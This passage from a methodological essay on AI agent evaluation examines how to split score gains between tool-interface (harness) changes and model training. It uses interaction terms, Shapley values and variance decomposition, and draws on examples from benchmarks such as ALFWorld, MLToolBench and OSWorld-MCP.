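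### Do harnesses matter more than models?

Zhang and colleagues make the much broader claim that, on long tasks, harness variance is often at least as large as model variance among leading models of comparable quality. They define harness variance as the variance of one model's scores across different harnesses, and model variance as the variance of different models' scores in one harness.

The evidence from public leaderboards matches its sources, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the tool interface. Princeton's Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL) runs the same models in several harnesses. Its page *Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025)* reports that the model scored 68% on a small version of SWE-bench Verified in the SWE-agent harness and 34% in HAL's general-purpose harness. The SWE-agent run also cost about four times as much, so some of the gap may reflect extra computation. The general-purpose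 harness did better on GAIA, a benchmark of research questions, where the model scored 74.5% with it and 30.9% with a harness made for such research. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* reports that the largest differences observed from switching harness on SWE-bench Verified were 11% for GPT-5 and 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

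Zhang and colleagues also ran their own experiment with three models in three harnesses on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. Changing the harness moved a model's score by 8.5 to 13.0 points, while changing the model within a harness moved it by 2.5 to 5.0. The average harness variance was 7.8 times the average model variance. However, they picked the three models because a coding leaderboard ranked them close together, which keeps the model variance small almost by design. They also built the harnesses to differ widely. The weakest could not retry or check results, while the strongest could do both and also return to an earlier state. A wider choice of models or a narrower choice of harnesses would have changed the ratio.

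They also report that the ranking of two models flipped in six of nine comparisons between harnesses. Three of those flips depend on a lead of half a point, which is one run out of 200.

The gaps between harnesses and between models are closer in size in the leaderboard figures that Hu and colleagues collected for SWE-bench Verified. The best and worst harnesses for one model were 19.4 points apart, and the best and worst Claude models in one harness were 22.8 points apart. The Claude models weren't chosen to be equally good, so this doesn't contradict the claim, but it shows how much the claim depends on being restricted to comparable models.

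Zhang and colleagues say their claim would be refuted by an experiment that varies both model and harness on long tasks, uses comparable models, and finds more variance between models than between harnesses. But they judge which models are comparable by leaderboard scores, which, as they acknowledge, also depend on harnesses. If an experiment found large differences between models, a defender of the claim could always reply that the models weren't comparable. A decisive test would have to fix the choice of models and harnesses in advance, by some standard other than the disputed scores. Their evidence does support the more modest claim that a harness can matter as much as the choice between two leading models.

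### Four kinds of redesign

Much of the disagreement between these results comes from treating four kinds of interface change as one.

**New wording** changes how the agent expresses an action or how the tools describe it. This includes renaming a tool and most of the difference between MCP and CLI. It usually changes a score by a few points, but the effect can be much larger for particular models, such as Qwen3-14B in ALFWorld.

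**New grouping** divides the same actions differently among tools or calls, as in the merged, split and transaction schemas. It accounts for the largest losses in the schema experiments, though some models lost almost nothing.

**New operations** move work from the model into the harness. Examples are the `delete_columns` tool in *Spreadsheet-RL* and Agent S4's video functions, which replace dozens of clicks. The gain depends on how badly the model did that work before.

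**New information** lets the agent see something it would otherwise have to ask for or would miss. This often matters in graphical interfaces, where an agent that works from occasional screenshots can miss a message that vanishes after a second. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Augmenting Interface Usability Heuristics for Reliable Computer-Use Agents*, redesigned applications to keep such information visible and made other changes, such as steadier layouts and clearer controls. With the same agents, success on the affected tasks rose by as much as 46 points.

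Most redesigns combine several kinds of change. SWE-agent's edit command added a new operation and displayed its result, which raised the score from 10.3% to 15.0%. Adding a linter that reported errors and blocked bad edits raised it to 18.0%.

The kinds of interface change also differ in whether training could replace them. A model that fails because of how its tools are worded or grouped already has every action it needs, so training with the old tools might fix the problem. Training might also teach a model to do in several careful steps what a new operation does in one. But training cannot put the current state of a file or screen into the weights beforehand. A trained agent can learn to request that information if the old interface provides a way to do so, though this takes extra calls. Otherwise, the interface has to change.

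## Which runs are needed to divide a gain, and how is the division calculated?

In the invented project, success rose from 20% to 38% with new tools and then to 50% with training. The team didn't test the trained model with the original tools, so the three scores don't show how much the new tools would have added if the team had trained the model first.

Suppose the trained model scores 32% with the old tools. Training then adds 12 points with either set of tools, and the new tools add 18 points to either checkpoint, so the order of counting makes no difference. But if the trained model scores 45% with the old tools, training adds 25 points with those tools, and the new tools add only 5 more. The division then depends on the order. Tools get 18 points and training 12 if the tools are counted first, or 5 and 25 if training is counted first, and both divisions are equally accurate.

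### The arithmetic of four scores

S(U, A) is the score of the untrained checkpoint under the original interface, and T is a trained checkpoint that the team tests under both interfaces. In most projects, T is TB, the checkpoint trained with the new tools. The last column uses the invented project, with 45% as the fourth score.

| Effect | Calculation | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Interface effect before training | S(U, B) − S(U, A) | 38 − 20 = 18 |
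| Interface effect after training | S(T, B) − S(T, A) | 50 − 45 = 5 |
| Training effect under A | S(T, A) − S(U, A) | 45 − 20 = 25 |
| Training effect under B | S(T, B) − S(U, B) | 50 − 38 = 12 |

The interaction is the interface effect after training minus the interface effect before it, here 5 − 18 = −13. Subtracting the training effect under A from the training effect under B gives the same number, because both subtractions equal S(T, B) − S(T, A) − S(U, B) + S(U, A). So if training reduces the interface effect by 13 points, changing the interface also reduces the training effect by 13 points. The interaction is positive when each change adds more to the score with the other present, and negative when each adds less, for instance because both fix the same failures.

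A staged report gives the score after each change. If the interface changes first, the total gain is

S(T, B) − S(U, A) = [S(U, B) − S(U, A)] + [S(T, B) − S(U, B)].

The stages always add up to the total because the middle score, S(U, B), is added in one and subtracted in the other. Their sum is therefore no evidence that the division is right. If a faulty parser had lowered S(U, B) from 38% to 30%, the stages would be 10 and 20 points, which still sum to 30. The same is true when training is counted first, which makes S(T, A) the middle score.

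Real projects often change more than two things. The spreadsheet agent of Chi and colleagues gained 3.6 points from new instructions, then 3.7 from new tools, then 4.1 from training. Three changes can be present or absent in eight combinations, of which Chi and colleagues reported four, and a team could have introduced the changes in six orders. We can't tell from those four combinations how much the new instructions would have helped the trained model, or whether the tools would have helped as much without the new instructions.

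### Averaging the orders

Averaging over all possible orders avoids having to choose one. Lloyd Shapley proposed this rule in 1953 for sharing a group's winnings among its members, and the result is called the Shapley value. With two changes, the interface's share is the average of its effects before and after training, and training's share is the average of its effects under A and B. In the example, the interface's share is (18 + 5)/2 = 11.5 points and training's is (25 + 12)/2 = 18.5, which again add up to 30.

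Another way to calculate the same shares is to add half the interaction to the effect each change has on its own, so the tools get 18 − 6.5 and training gets 25 − 6.5. The equal split is a convention that comes from treating the two changes symmetrically, and the four scores don't establish that it is correct. The interaction exists only when both changes are present, so no experiment could determine how much of it belongs to the tools.

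The average is still useful for comparing many projects consistently, but it is a poor guide to a particular decision because it usually differs from the gain any team will get. Here the average is 11.5 points, but the new tools will add 5 points for a team that already has the trained model and 18 for a team with the untrained model.

### A nearly additive case

*Learning to Rewrite Tool Descriptions for Reliable LLM-Agent Tool Use* contains two complete tables of this kind. Its system, Trace-Free+, is a small language model trained to rewrite tool descriptions without trying the tools first. For example, one tool rates how walkable an address is. In its original description, the `format` argument selects a "movie, series, episode", which was apparently meant for another tool. In the rewritten description, the argument must be `json` or empty. Although the rewriting model is trained, its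 rewrites count as an interface change here because the weights of the agent that reads the descriptions stay the same.

The agent was Qwen3-4B-Instruct, with and without fine-tuning on tool use. It had to answer requests that call for one or more web services, and a request counted as a success only if the agent chose the right tool and made a working call at every step. These are the success rates on the two benchmarks:

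| Agent | StableToolBench, original descriptions | StableToolBench, rewritten | RestBench, original descriptions | RestBench, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 37.4% | 40.1% | 54.1% | 62.1% |
| Fine-tuned | 40.0% | 41.8% | 55.0% | 62.9% |

On StableToolBench, the rewritten descriptions add 2.7 points before training and 1.8 after it. Fine-tuning adds 2.6 points with the original descriptions and 1.7 with the rewritten ones. Averaged over the two orders, the descriptions account for 2.25 points of the 4.4-point gain and training for 2.15. The order hardly matters, and the interaction of −0.9 points is small enough that it may be due to chance. On RestBench, the interaction is only −0.1 points, and in either order the descriptions account for about 8 of the 8.8 points gained.

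The paper calls better descriptions a "force multiplier" for fine-tuning, which would require a positive interaction, but neither benchmark shows one. The scores do support the weaker claim that the two changes are complementary, since combining them scores higher than either alone.

The paper also prints relative gains next to the scores, and three of the six don't match the scores. For StableToolBench, it prints +10.7% for the descriptions alone, +10.7% for fine-tuning alone and +11.7% for both, but the scores give 7.2%, 7.0% and 11.8%. For RestBench, it prints 1.0% for fine-tuning alone, but the scores give 1.7%. If the percentages were right and the scores wrong, the conclusion would change. On StableToolBench, a gain of 10.7% from 37.4% would put the score for each change alone at 41.4%. The interaction would then be −3.6 points, and either change alone would have produced almost all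 of the combined gain. Readers can catch such errors only if a paper prints the scores.

The lower row is also somewhat ambiguous. The researchers fine-tuned the agent on tools that don't appear in the test requests, but their account of the experiment doesn't specify whether the agent saw the original or the rewritten descriptions of those tools. The fine-tuned agent could therefore be TA or TB. If it trained with the original descriptions, the 41.8% comes from a model reading a style of description it had not trained on, and a model trained with the rewritten ones might have done better.

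### A large interaction

The order matters far more in *MLToolBench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), where agents improve machine-learning programs. Each task supplies a working but mediocre program, and the agent succeeds if its version beats the original by more than 10%. Under interface A, the agent can edit files and run code. Interface B adds diagnostic tools that report, for example, missing values, unbalanced classes or a training curve that has stopped improving. The agent could find out most of this under A by writing its own code, but the tools reduce each check to a single call.

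Yu and colleagues first fine-tuned two Qwen models on recorded runs by Gemini 3.6 Flash, which had the diagnostic tools and written guidance on how to investigate each task. They then trained each model using RL with an added reward for individual tool calls, a method they call SPICE. A frozen copy of the model calculates each call's probability with and without a summary of a known good solution in its input. The call earns a bonus if the summary makes it more probable and a penalty if the summary makes it less probable. The agent never sees the summaries.

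The models were tested on 25 tasks similar to the training tasks (in-domain) and 10 with new data sources or goals (out-of-domain), with ten runs per task.

| Model and tasks | U under A | U under B | TB under A | TB under B | Interface effect before / after training | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, in-domain | 34.4% | 35.6% | 51.2% | 69.2% | 1.2 / 18.0 | +16.8 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, out-of-domain | 29% | 31% | 41% | 48% | 2 / 7 | +5 |
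| Qwen3-8B, in-domain | 24.4% | 24.8% | 49.2% | 52.4% | 0.4 / 3.2 | +2.8 |
| Qwen3-8B, out-of-domain | 23% | 20% | 28% | 36% | −3 / 8 | +11 |

In the first row, the total gain is 34.8 points. If the tools come first, they add 1.2 points and training adds 33.6. If training comes first, it adds 16.8 points and the tools add 18.0. Averaged over the two orders, the tools add 9.6 points and training adds 25.2. Someone who tested the tools only on the untrained model would have dropped them as useless, although removing them from the finished agent lowers its score by 18 points.

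The abstract reports the rise from 35.6% to 69.2%. Both models had the diagnostic tools, so this gain is an effect of training, but it includes the whole interaction between training and tools. The rise from 51.2% to 69.2% is an equally valid measure of the tools' effect, and it includes the same interaction. The two gains sum to 51.6 points, more than the total gain of 34.8, because the 16.8-point interaction is counted twice.

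Untrained models often did worse with the diagnostics. In-domain, Gemini 3.6 Flash lost 4.0 points, Claude Sonnet 5 lost 2.4 and DeepSeek-Coder-33B lost 8.0. For example, in a Gemini run on predicting Titanic survivors, the outlier tool flagged every passenger who had a parent or child aboard, because most passengers had none. Gemini treated the flagged data as defective, deleted rows and changed the class weights. The program's validation accuracy fell from 79.7% to 73.4%.

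A model can also learn how to act on a diagnosis from instructions instead of training. When Gemini received guidance written with knowledge of the solutions, its in-domain score was 68.4% without the diagnostic tools and 74.4% with them. The tools therefore lowered its score by 4 points without guidance and raised it by 6 with guidance, an interaction of +10 points with the weights fixed. A project that adds instructions while training could easily attribute such an interaction to training. But prompts did little for the untrained Qwen3.5-35B-A3B. Yu and colleagues wrote reusable guides from Gemini's runs on the training tasks, and the best guide raised Qwen's score with the tools from 35.6% to 39.2%, far below the 69.2% it reached after training.

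The size of the interaction also depends on the training method. On a subset of five tasks, the diagnostic tools raised the 35-billion-parameter model's score by 6 points after fine-tuning alone and by 6 after ordinary RL, which rewards only the final result. They raised it by 22 after RL with SPICE. Each score comes from only 50 runs, but these results are a reason not to treat 16.8 points as a general fact about diagnostic tools and training.

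### The missing row

These scores fill only four of the six cells. The 51.2% comes from a model that was trained with the diagnostic tools and then tested without them. Nobody trained a model with RL without the tools, so the row for TA is empty.

The 18-point interface effect therefore measures only how much the finished agent loses without its tools. A team deciding whether to build such tools usually wants to know how much better its agent will be if it trains with them than if it trains without them, and that requires TA under A. A model trained without diagnostics might have learned to write its own checks and reached 60%, in which case the tools would add 9.2 points. If it had reached only 45%, they would add 24.2.

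Different questions therefore need different runs:

| Question | Calculation | Training runs |
|---|---|---|
| What do the new tools add to the untrained model? | S(U, B) − S(U, A) | None |
| What does training add once the new tools are in place? | S(TB, B) − S(U, B) | One |
| What would the finished agent lose without the new tools? | S(TB, B) − S(TB, A) | One |
| What do the new tools add if the team trains either way? | S(TB, B) − S(TA, A) | Two |
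| With the new tools in use, is it better to have trained with them? | S(TB, B) − S(TA, B) | Two |

In the fourth calculation, both the weights and the interface change, so the result is not an interface effect. It can differ greatly from the interface's effect on the untrained model. In the prompt-template experiment of Liu, Chen and colleagues, for example, two formats differed by about 25 points before RL, but the gap almost vanished after a separate RL run with each.

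A test by Yu and colleagues gives some evidence on whether the 18 points reflect real use of the diagnostics or just the disruption caused by removing the model's tools. They let the trained model keep all its tools but replaced the result of one randomly chosen diagnostic call with a notice that the measurements were unavailable. Success fell from 69.2% to 54.4%, but only to 68.4% when they instead reworded the result and kept the facts. After ordinary RL, hiding a result lowered success by only 1.6 points. The model trained with SPICE evidently relies on the content of the tool results. Still, an agent that requests a measurement and doesn't get it may do worse than one that never learned to request it, so this test can't replace evaluating a model trained without the tools.

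For the fine-tuning step, Yu and colleagues did train such a model. As a control, they collected the same number of Gemini runs without diagnostic tools or guidance and fine-tuned Qwen3.5-35B-A3B on those. The in-domain scores before RL are:

| Checkpoint | Evaluated under A | Evaluated under B |
|---|---|---|
| U (untrained) | 34.4% | 35.6% |
| TA (fine-tuned on runs without the tools) | shown only in a chart | 39.2% |
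| TB (fine-tuned on runs with the tools and guidance) | 39.6% | 44.4% |

The control in the middle row makes it possible to divide the 8.8 points that fine-tuning added under B. Fine-tuning on runs without the diagnostic tools added 3.6 points, even though the model had never practised with the tools available in the test. The remaining 5.2 points depended on the different demonstrations.

Those demonstrations differed in two ways, since Gemini had both the tools and the guidance. Yu and colleagues later added a third version, in which Gemini had the tools but no guidance, and the student scored 41.2%. Letting Gemini use the tools therefore accounted for only 2.0 of the 5.2 points, and giving it guidance, which the student never saw directly, accounted for the other 3.2. On the out-of-domain tasks, the tools accounted for 3 points and the guidance for 6. Attributing all 5.2 points to training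 with the new interface would have wrongly included the effect of the guidance.

The results differ for the smaller model, Qwen3-8B. With the diagnostic tools available in the test, it scored 24.8% before fine-tuning, 25.2% after fine-tuning on the tool-free runs, and 38.4% after fine-tuning on the runs with tools and guidance. That last version still scored 36.8% when tested without the diagnostic tools, so most of what it learned from those runs evidently didn't require having the tools available. Guidance is again a plausible reason, although Yu and colleagues separated the effects of tools and guidance only for the larger model.

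Adding a tool-free row for RL would have been practical, since it required only one more training run and two more evaluations. The run could have started from the existing tool-free fine-tuned checkpoint and been similar in length to the SPICE stage, whose 100 updates took about four and a half hours on eight H200 processors. Teams that can't do a second training run can at least test their trained checkpoint under the old interface.

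### Percentage points and odds

Whether tools and training interact can depend on the scale. Suppose new tools raise an untrained model's success rate from 10% to 20% and a trained model's from 40% to 60%. The gains are 10 and 20 percentage points, so the interaction is +10 points. But the odds of success (successes per failure) rise by a factor of 2.25 in both cases, from 1/9 to 1/4 for the untrained model and from 2/3 to 3/2 for the trained one. On the log-odds scale, equal factors become equal differences, so the interaction is zero.

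Changing the scale can also create an interaction. If the tools raise one model from 50% to 55% and another from 90% to 95%, they add 5 points to each. But they multiply the first model's odds of success by 1.2 and the second's by 2.1, because they remove a tenth of the first model's failures and half of the second's.

The two real cases give similar results on either scale. In *MLToolBench*, the diagnostic tools multiply the 35-billion-parameter model's odds of in-domain success by 1.05 before training and 2.14 after, so the large interaction remains. On StableToolBench, the rewritten descriptions multiply the odds by 1.12 before fine-tuning and 1.08 after, so the slight overlap remains too.

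If a model scores lower with tools before training and higher with them afterwards, no change of scale that preserves the order of scores can make the two effects equal. Qwen3-8B's out-of-domain score fell from 23% to 20% with the diagnostic tools before training, and rose from 28% to 36% with them afterwards. The loss is only three runs out of 100, so it could easily be luck, but a well-measured reversal would be stronger evidence of an interaction than a difference between two gains.

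Percentage points are the natural scale for a team that wants to know how many more tasks its agent will complete. Log-odds are more informative when some scores are close to 0% or 100%, where even a large improvement can move the score by only a few points. But log-odds aren't always more accurate. Suppose half of a benchmark's tasks are impossible, and on the other half the tools multiply the odds of success by four for both checkpoints, raising one from 50% to 80% and the other from 80% to 94%. The scores on the whole benchmark rise from 25% to 40% and from 40% to 47%. The overall odds rise by factors of 2 and 1.33, which looks like an interaction although there is none on any solvable task. Researchers should at least choose the scale before they see the results, and those who claim an interaction should check whether it also appears on the other scale.

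### Many models and many harnesses

With more than two models or harnesses there is no single starting point and no single gain to divide. Zhang and colleagues instead propose dividing the variance of the scores, which measures how widely they spread around their overall average. For model M in harness H, with every combination weighted equally,

Var[S(M, H)] = Var over models of each model's average + Var over harnesses of each harness's average + Var of the interaction.

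The interaction for a model-harness pair is the pair's score, minus the model's average, minus the harness's average, plus the overall average. It shows how much better or worse the pair does than expected from the model and the harness separately.

The 35-billion-parameter model's in-domain scores give a small example, where the two models are the untrained and trained checkpoints and the two harnesses are the original and extended tools. The overall average is 47.6%. The untrained checkpoint averages 35.0% and the trained one 60.2%, while the original tools average 42.8% and the extended tools 52.4%. The gaps of 25.2 points between checkpoints and 9.6 points between harnesses match the Shapley averages. The trained model with the extended tools scores 69.2 − 60.2 − 52.4 + 47.6 = 4.2 points above what we would expect if the two effects simply added, and the other three combinations also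 differ from their expected scores by 4.2 points.

| Component | Variance (squared points) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint | 158.8 | 79.6% |
| Interface | 23.0 | 11.6% |
| Interaction | 17.6 | 8.8% |
| Total | 199.4 | 100% |

A share of variance can't stand in for a share of a gain. Training gets 72% of the gain in the Shapley division but 80% of the variance. Variance squares the differences, which exaggerates the larger one, and it keeps the interaction as a separate item. It also has no sign, so a harness that lowers a model's score contributes as much variance as one that raises it by the same amount.

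Zhang and colleagues use "harness variance" for two quantities. In their formula, it is the variance of the harness averages, which is 23.0 in this example. In their thesis statement, it is the variance of one model's scores across harnesses, which averages 40.7 over the two checkpoints. The second figure is larger because it includes the interaction. Model variance within a harness also includes the interaction, so adding it to the second quantity would count the interaction twice. The ratio of 7.8 from their own experiment compares the averages of these two variances, and it would be larger if the interaction were removed from both.

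They also argue that the harness and interaction terms together outweigh the model term, but this credits the whole interaction to the harness. Crediting it to the model would be equally justified. This is another form of the dispute over how to assign the 16.8 points in *MLToolBench*, and it can't be resolved from the data either.

For practical evaluation, Zhang and colleagues accept two designs. A locked-harness protocol runs every model in one named harness. It produces a clean ranking for that harness only and can't detect an interaction between model and harness. A factorial protocol runs every model in every harness and reports all the components, along with the number of times two models swap places in the ranking. Each combination needs more than one run per task. Otherwise, random variation between runs ends up in the interaction term, where it can't be distinguished from models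 suiting some harnesses better than others.

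## Does the benefit of training depend on the interface used during training?

In a June 2026 study on ALFWorld, Kim and colleagues used two RL algorithms to train two small models separately under each of three harnesses, so their results include the TA row that *MLToolBench* left empty.

### Three harnesses for one household

An ALFWorld task asks the agent to do a chore, such as heating a mug and putting it on the coffee table. The agent has 13 tools and at most 50 turns. The tools do the same things in all three harnesses, which differ in what they tell the agent:

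- The low harness describes each tool in one line. After every call it gives the goal, the agent's location and what the agent now observes.
- The middle harness adds a line of "valid tools", naming the tools that would work in the current state.
- The high harness keeps that list and adds a line naming the object the agent is carrying. It also has much fuller tool descriptions. Where the low harness describes `Use` as "Use an object", the high one explains that turning on a lamp while holding the target object completes a lamp task.

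The low harness corresponds to interface A and the high harness to interface B. The models were Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B, with 3,553 tasks for training and 274 for testing. Training took 500 steps, and in each step the model made eight attempts at each of 16 tasks. A success earned a reward of 10, and each invalid call received a penalty of 0.1.

The two algorithms assign credit differently. GRPO (group-relative policy optimization) compares each attempt with the others at the same task and gives every step of an attempt the same credit, (R − μ)/σ, where R is the attempt's reward and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. It therefore penalizes even the sensible steps in a failed attempt. GiGPO (group-in-group policy optimization) adds a second term, which compares steps taken from the same state in different attempts. If two attempts reach the same closed drawer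 and only the one that opens it completes the task, opening the drawer gets extra credit.

### What training added under each harness

The table gives success before and after training, with the training effect in brackets. Each trained model was tested under the harness it had trained with.

| Model and algorithm | Low harness | Middle harness | High harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, GRPO | 1.3% → 56.0% (+54.7) | 3.3% → 61.7% (+58.4) | 13.9% → 69.7% (+55.8) |
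| 3B, GiGPO | 1.3% → 65.6% (+64.3) | 3.3% → 83.2% (+79.9) | 13.9% → 82.1% (+68.2) |
| 7B, GRPO | 7.4% → 55.6% (+48.2) | 16.1% → 76.2% (+60.1) | 29.0% → 77.9% (+48.9) |
| 7B, GiGPO | 7.4% → 81.0% (+73.6) | 16.1% → 83.0% (+66.9) | 29.0% → 86.9% (+57.9) |

The high harness produced a higher final score than the low one in every row, but it did not generally make training more effective. With GRPO, training added almost the same number of points under both harnesses. With GiGPO, the 7B model gained less under the high harness because it started higher there but finished only slightly higher than under the low one. In the other three rows, training had the largest effect under the middle harness. On the odds scale, training had a larger effect under the low harness than under the high one in all four rows.

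The GRPO gains were nearly equal overall with the two harnesses, but they differed widely by type of task. On simple fetch-and-place tasks, the untrained 3B model scored 6.2% with the low harness and 35.0% with the high one. After training it scored 80.2% and 81.4%, so the harness made little difference. On tasks with two objects, it scored zero with both harnesses before training. Afterwards it still scored 0.0% with the low harness but reached 21.1% with the high one. Training removed the high harness's advantage on the simple tasks and created one on the two-object tasks, and these changes roughly cancelled out overall.

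One of the study's main findings is that the 3B model trained under the high harness beat the 7B model trained under the low one by 14.1 points when both were trained with GRPO. With GiGPO, the lead was only 1.1 points. Lamp tasks account for 8.8 of the 14.1 points. The 7B model trained with GRPO under the low harness failed all 31 of them, although it had solved 18.3% before training. Kim and colleagues average over three seeds, but these are probably repeated tests of each trained model, because they are mentioned in the description of the evaluation and the trained models' scores vary by no more than 2.4 points. If so, the failure on lamp tasks could be an accident of a single training run.

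The study also reports that, without training, better models gain more from a good harness. GPT-5 Mini went from 28.1% to 68.3%, a larger rise than either Qwen model's. By contrast, *HarnessX* (2026), a system that redesigns harnesses automatically, found the largest gains in smaller, weaker models. Measuring gains in percentage points rather than odds may explain part of the disagreement. In ALFWorld, the high harness multiplied the 3B model's odds of success by about 12 and the other two models' odds by 5 or 6.

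### When training cannot start

The benefit of training depends most clearly on the harness when the training tasks are hard. In another experiment, Kim and colleagues trained the models only on tasks that involve cleaning, heating or cooling an object, then tested them on all 274 tasks. With GRPO, the 3B model improved from 3.3% to 41.5% under the middle harness and from 13.9% to 69.7% under the high one. Under the low harness, training had no effect with either algorithm.

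The untrained 3B model completed none of the cleaning, heating or cooling tests with the low harness, so RL probably had too few successes to learn from. Cao and colleagues addressed the same problem with their search tool. Before training, the 3B model also could not do two-object tasks with any of the three harnesses, and it learned nothing when trained only on those tasks, whichever harness it used.

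The 7B model did learn from the two-object tasks, but how well that learning carried over to other tasks depended on the harness. Trained with GiGPO, it scored 28.8% on the full test under the low harness and 73.4% under the high one. On cooling tasks, which it had never practised, it scored 0.0% under the low harness and 51.4% under the high. The high harness includes the information that cooling an object requires carrying it to a fridge, so the model had less to learn from experience.

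### Adding the harness after training

Kim and colleagues also took the models trained under the low harness and tested them under the richer ones. This fills five of the six cells, all but TB under A, and gives three different answers to how many points the high harness is worth:

| Model and algorithm | To the untrained model: S(U, B) − S(U, A) | To the model trained under A: S(TA, B) − S(TA, A) | If the team trains either way: S(TB, B) − S(TA, A) |
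|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, GRPO | 12.6 | 3.6 | 13.7 |
| 3B, GiGPO | 12.6 | 2.0 | 16.5 |
| 7B, GRPO | 21.6 | −0.2 | 22.3 |
| 7B, GiGPO | 21.6 | 1.2 | 5.9 |

Models trained without the high harness benefited little from it. The largest shortfall was in the third row, where a model given the harness only after training scored 22.5 points below one trained with it. About 9.7 of those points again come from lamp tasks. The model still failed every one, even though the new tool description explained how to complete them. When trained with GiGPO, the same model fell only 4.7 points short.

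Training the 3B low-harness models for another 100 steps under the high harness closed part of the gap. With GiGPO, success rose from 67.6% to 75.9%, still 6.2 points below the model that had used the high harness from the start. With GRPO, it rose from 59.6% to 63.3%, compared with 69.7% for the model that had used the high harness throughout. The retrained models had 600 steps in total and the others had 500, so the remaining gap isn't due to less training.

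### How much of this is supplied information?

The ALFWorld simulator generates the list of valid tools from the full state of the house, which it tracks. Kim and colleagues call this list an oracle-style signal and acknowledge that a developer without the simulator would have to spend effort exploring the environment to get the same information. Part of the interface effect therefore comes from telling the agent which tools will work, which it would otherwise have to find out for itself. Some real software gives similar help, such as greying out unavailable menu items, but with a web service the agent usually learns that a call is impossible only by trying it.

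The high harness adds both the line about the carried object and the fuller descriptions, so the experiment can't show how much of its advantage over the middle harness comes from each. A harness could produce the line by keeping track of earlier calls, but the fuller descriptions need an expert or a good deal of trial and error.

A check in WebShop, the simulated online shop, is more realistic in this respect. Both harnesses list the available actions, since a web page shows its own buttons. The richer one adds only a line listing the product options selected so far, which the agent could work out from its history. After training with GiGPO, the 3B model completed 54.7% of purchases without that line and 65.3% with it. The check has no scores for the untrained model, so we can't tell whether the line made training more effective or would have helped the untrained model just as much.

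Kim and colleagues conclude that harness design and training "cannot be treated as separable design choices". Their results support this as practical advice for small models. A team that plans to use a richer harness should train with it, and a poor harness can prevent training from working at all. Models trained under the high harness also coped better when the tools were later renamed and regrouped. But how much the benefit of training depended on the harness varied greatly with the algorithm, and the two trained models were both small and from the same family. Kim and colleagues limit the finding to small and medium-sized open models trained for a narrow set of tasks.

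### Screen-only and mixed training

In *ToolCUA*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied an interface that adds operations. With interface A, their agent controls a desktop computer through screenshots, clicks and typing. Interface B adds tools, such as one that creates a pivot table in a single call. They trained Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that reads images and text, and tested it on 333 tasks from OSWorld-MCP.

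Their paper argues that mixed training is more effective because it reached 46.85%, while screen-only training reached 42.05%. But each model was tested in the action space it had trained in, so the 4.8-point gap includes the benefit of having tools during the test. Another table in the paper supplies most of the missing scores:

| Checkpoint | Screen only (A) | Screen and tools (B) |
|---|---|---|
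| U (untrained) | 29.0% | 28.2% |
| TA (screen-only training) | 42.05% | not reported |
| TB (mixed training) | 42.9% | 46.85% |

When tested without tools, the model with mixed training scored only about 0.9 points higher than the one with screen-only training, a difference of three tasks. The other 3.9 points of its advantage came from giving it tools during the test. Mixed training therefore taught the agent to use tools but made it little better at using a screen. The untrained model almost never used the tools and scored 0.8 points lower when it had them, so the interaction between training and tools is +4.7 points.

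ToolCUA reports a similar pattern on 107 Windows tasks. Tools lowered the untrained model's score from 28.0% to 26.8% and raised the trained model's from 37.7% to 40.5%. This is useful support because the agent had not trained on Windows tasks.

The two training programmes differed in more than the action space. Mixed training had an extra RL stage that focused on moments when the agent should switch between screen and tools, and its reward favoured appropriate tool use. The team also rewrote the tools' results to make them shorter and easier for the agent to read. The rewriting probably made no difference to an untrained model that hardly ever called a tool, but it may have helped the trained one.

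The size of the training effect is less certain because 141 of the 339 tasks used for the final RL stage came directly from OSWorld, the benchmark that OSWorld-MCP extends. Success still rose from 9.8% to 23.9% on tasks involving several applications, which the team kept out of that stage.

### Help that disappears before the test

The richer harness in ALFWorld stayed in place during the test. In *Don't Just Fine-tune the Agent, Tune the Environment*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025) used a more helpful interface only for training. Their method, Environment Tuning, returns hints when tool calls fail. For example, if an agent tries to book a flight with a city name, the ordinary environment reports that no route is available, while the modified one reports that the airport code is invalid, which suggests looking up the code first.

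Training has four stages. The first rewards correctly formed calls. The second and third add the hints and a reward for partial progress, and move from basic tasks to harder ones. The fourth turns the hints off so that the agent gets used to the ordinary error messages it will see in the test. Because the test is also run without hints, the final score belongs under interface A.

Qwen2.5-7B's score on multi-turn tasks from BFCL, the function-calling benchmark, rose from 7.00% to 36.92% after training on 400 examples in four stages, with hints that were removed before the last stage. Ordinary GRPO on the same examples reached 17.42%. The 19.5-point difference can't be credited to the hints alone, because ordinary GRPO also lacked the stages. The score was 15.50% after the first stage, then 25.83%, 32.00% and 36.92% after the next three. It still rose in the last stage, without the hints, so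 the agent had not become dependent on them.

Lu and colleagues ran a comparison that removes only the hints. On tasks with missing information or missing tools, training with hints improved performance by more than 20%. They report this as performance curves during training, but don't specify in the main text whether the hints were on when they measured performance. If the hints were on, the curves include their direct help as well as what the model learned from them. A clean test would be to train two models with the same stages and rewards, one with hints and one without, and test both without hints.

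### Optimising the harness and the weights together

If the best training depends on the harness and the best harness depends on the weights, a team might alternate between improving each. A common argument for this, given in *HarnessX*, is that a small model eventually can't make use of further improvements to its harness.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *WHALE*, alternate between the two. First the model attempts tasks under the current harness and trains on its own successes. Then Claude Opus 4.7 reads records of the runs and writes new versions of the harness, three at a time, and the system keeps whichever scores best on 256 practice tasks. The cycle then repeats. The team compared this with simpler methods, using models of 2 billion parameters for search questions and mathematics and 4 billion for chess puzzles:

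| What changes | Search questions | Mathematics | Chess puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harness only | 38.3% | 0.4% | 19.8% |
| Weights only | 38.3% | 15.4% | 22.2% |
| Weights and prompts, alternating | 35.3% | 17.9% | 25.7% |
| Weights first, then harness | 43.0% | 15.6% | not tested |
| Weights and harness, alternating | 48.3% | 24.8% | 29.8% |

The third row is a good control for the last row because it uses the same schedule and methods but allows changes only to the prompts. The difference of 4 to 13 points between the two rows shows the value of changing the rest of the harness.

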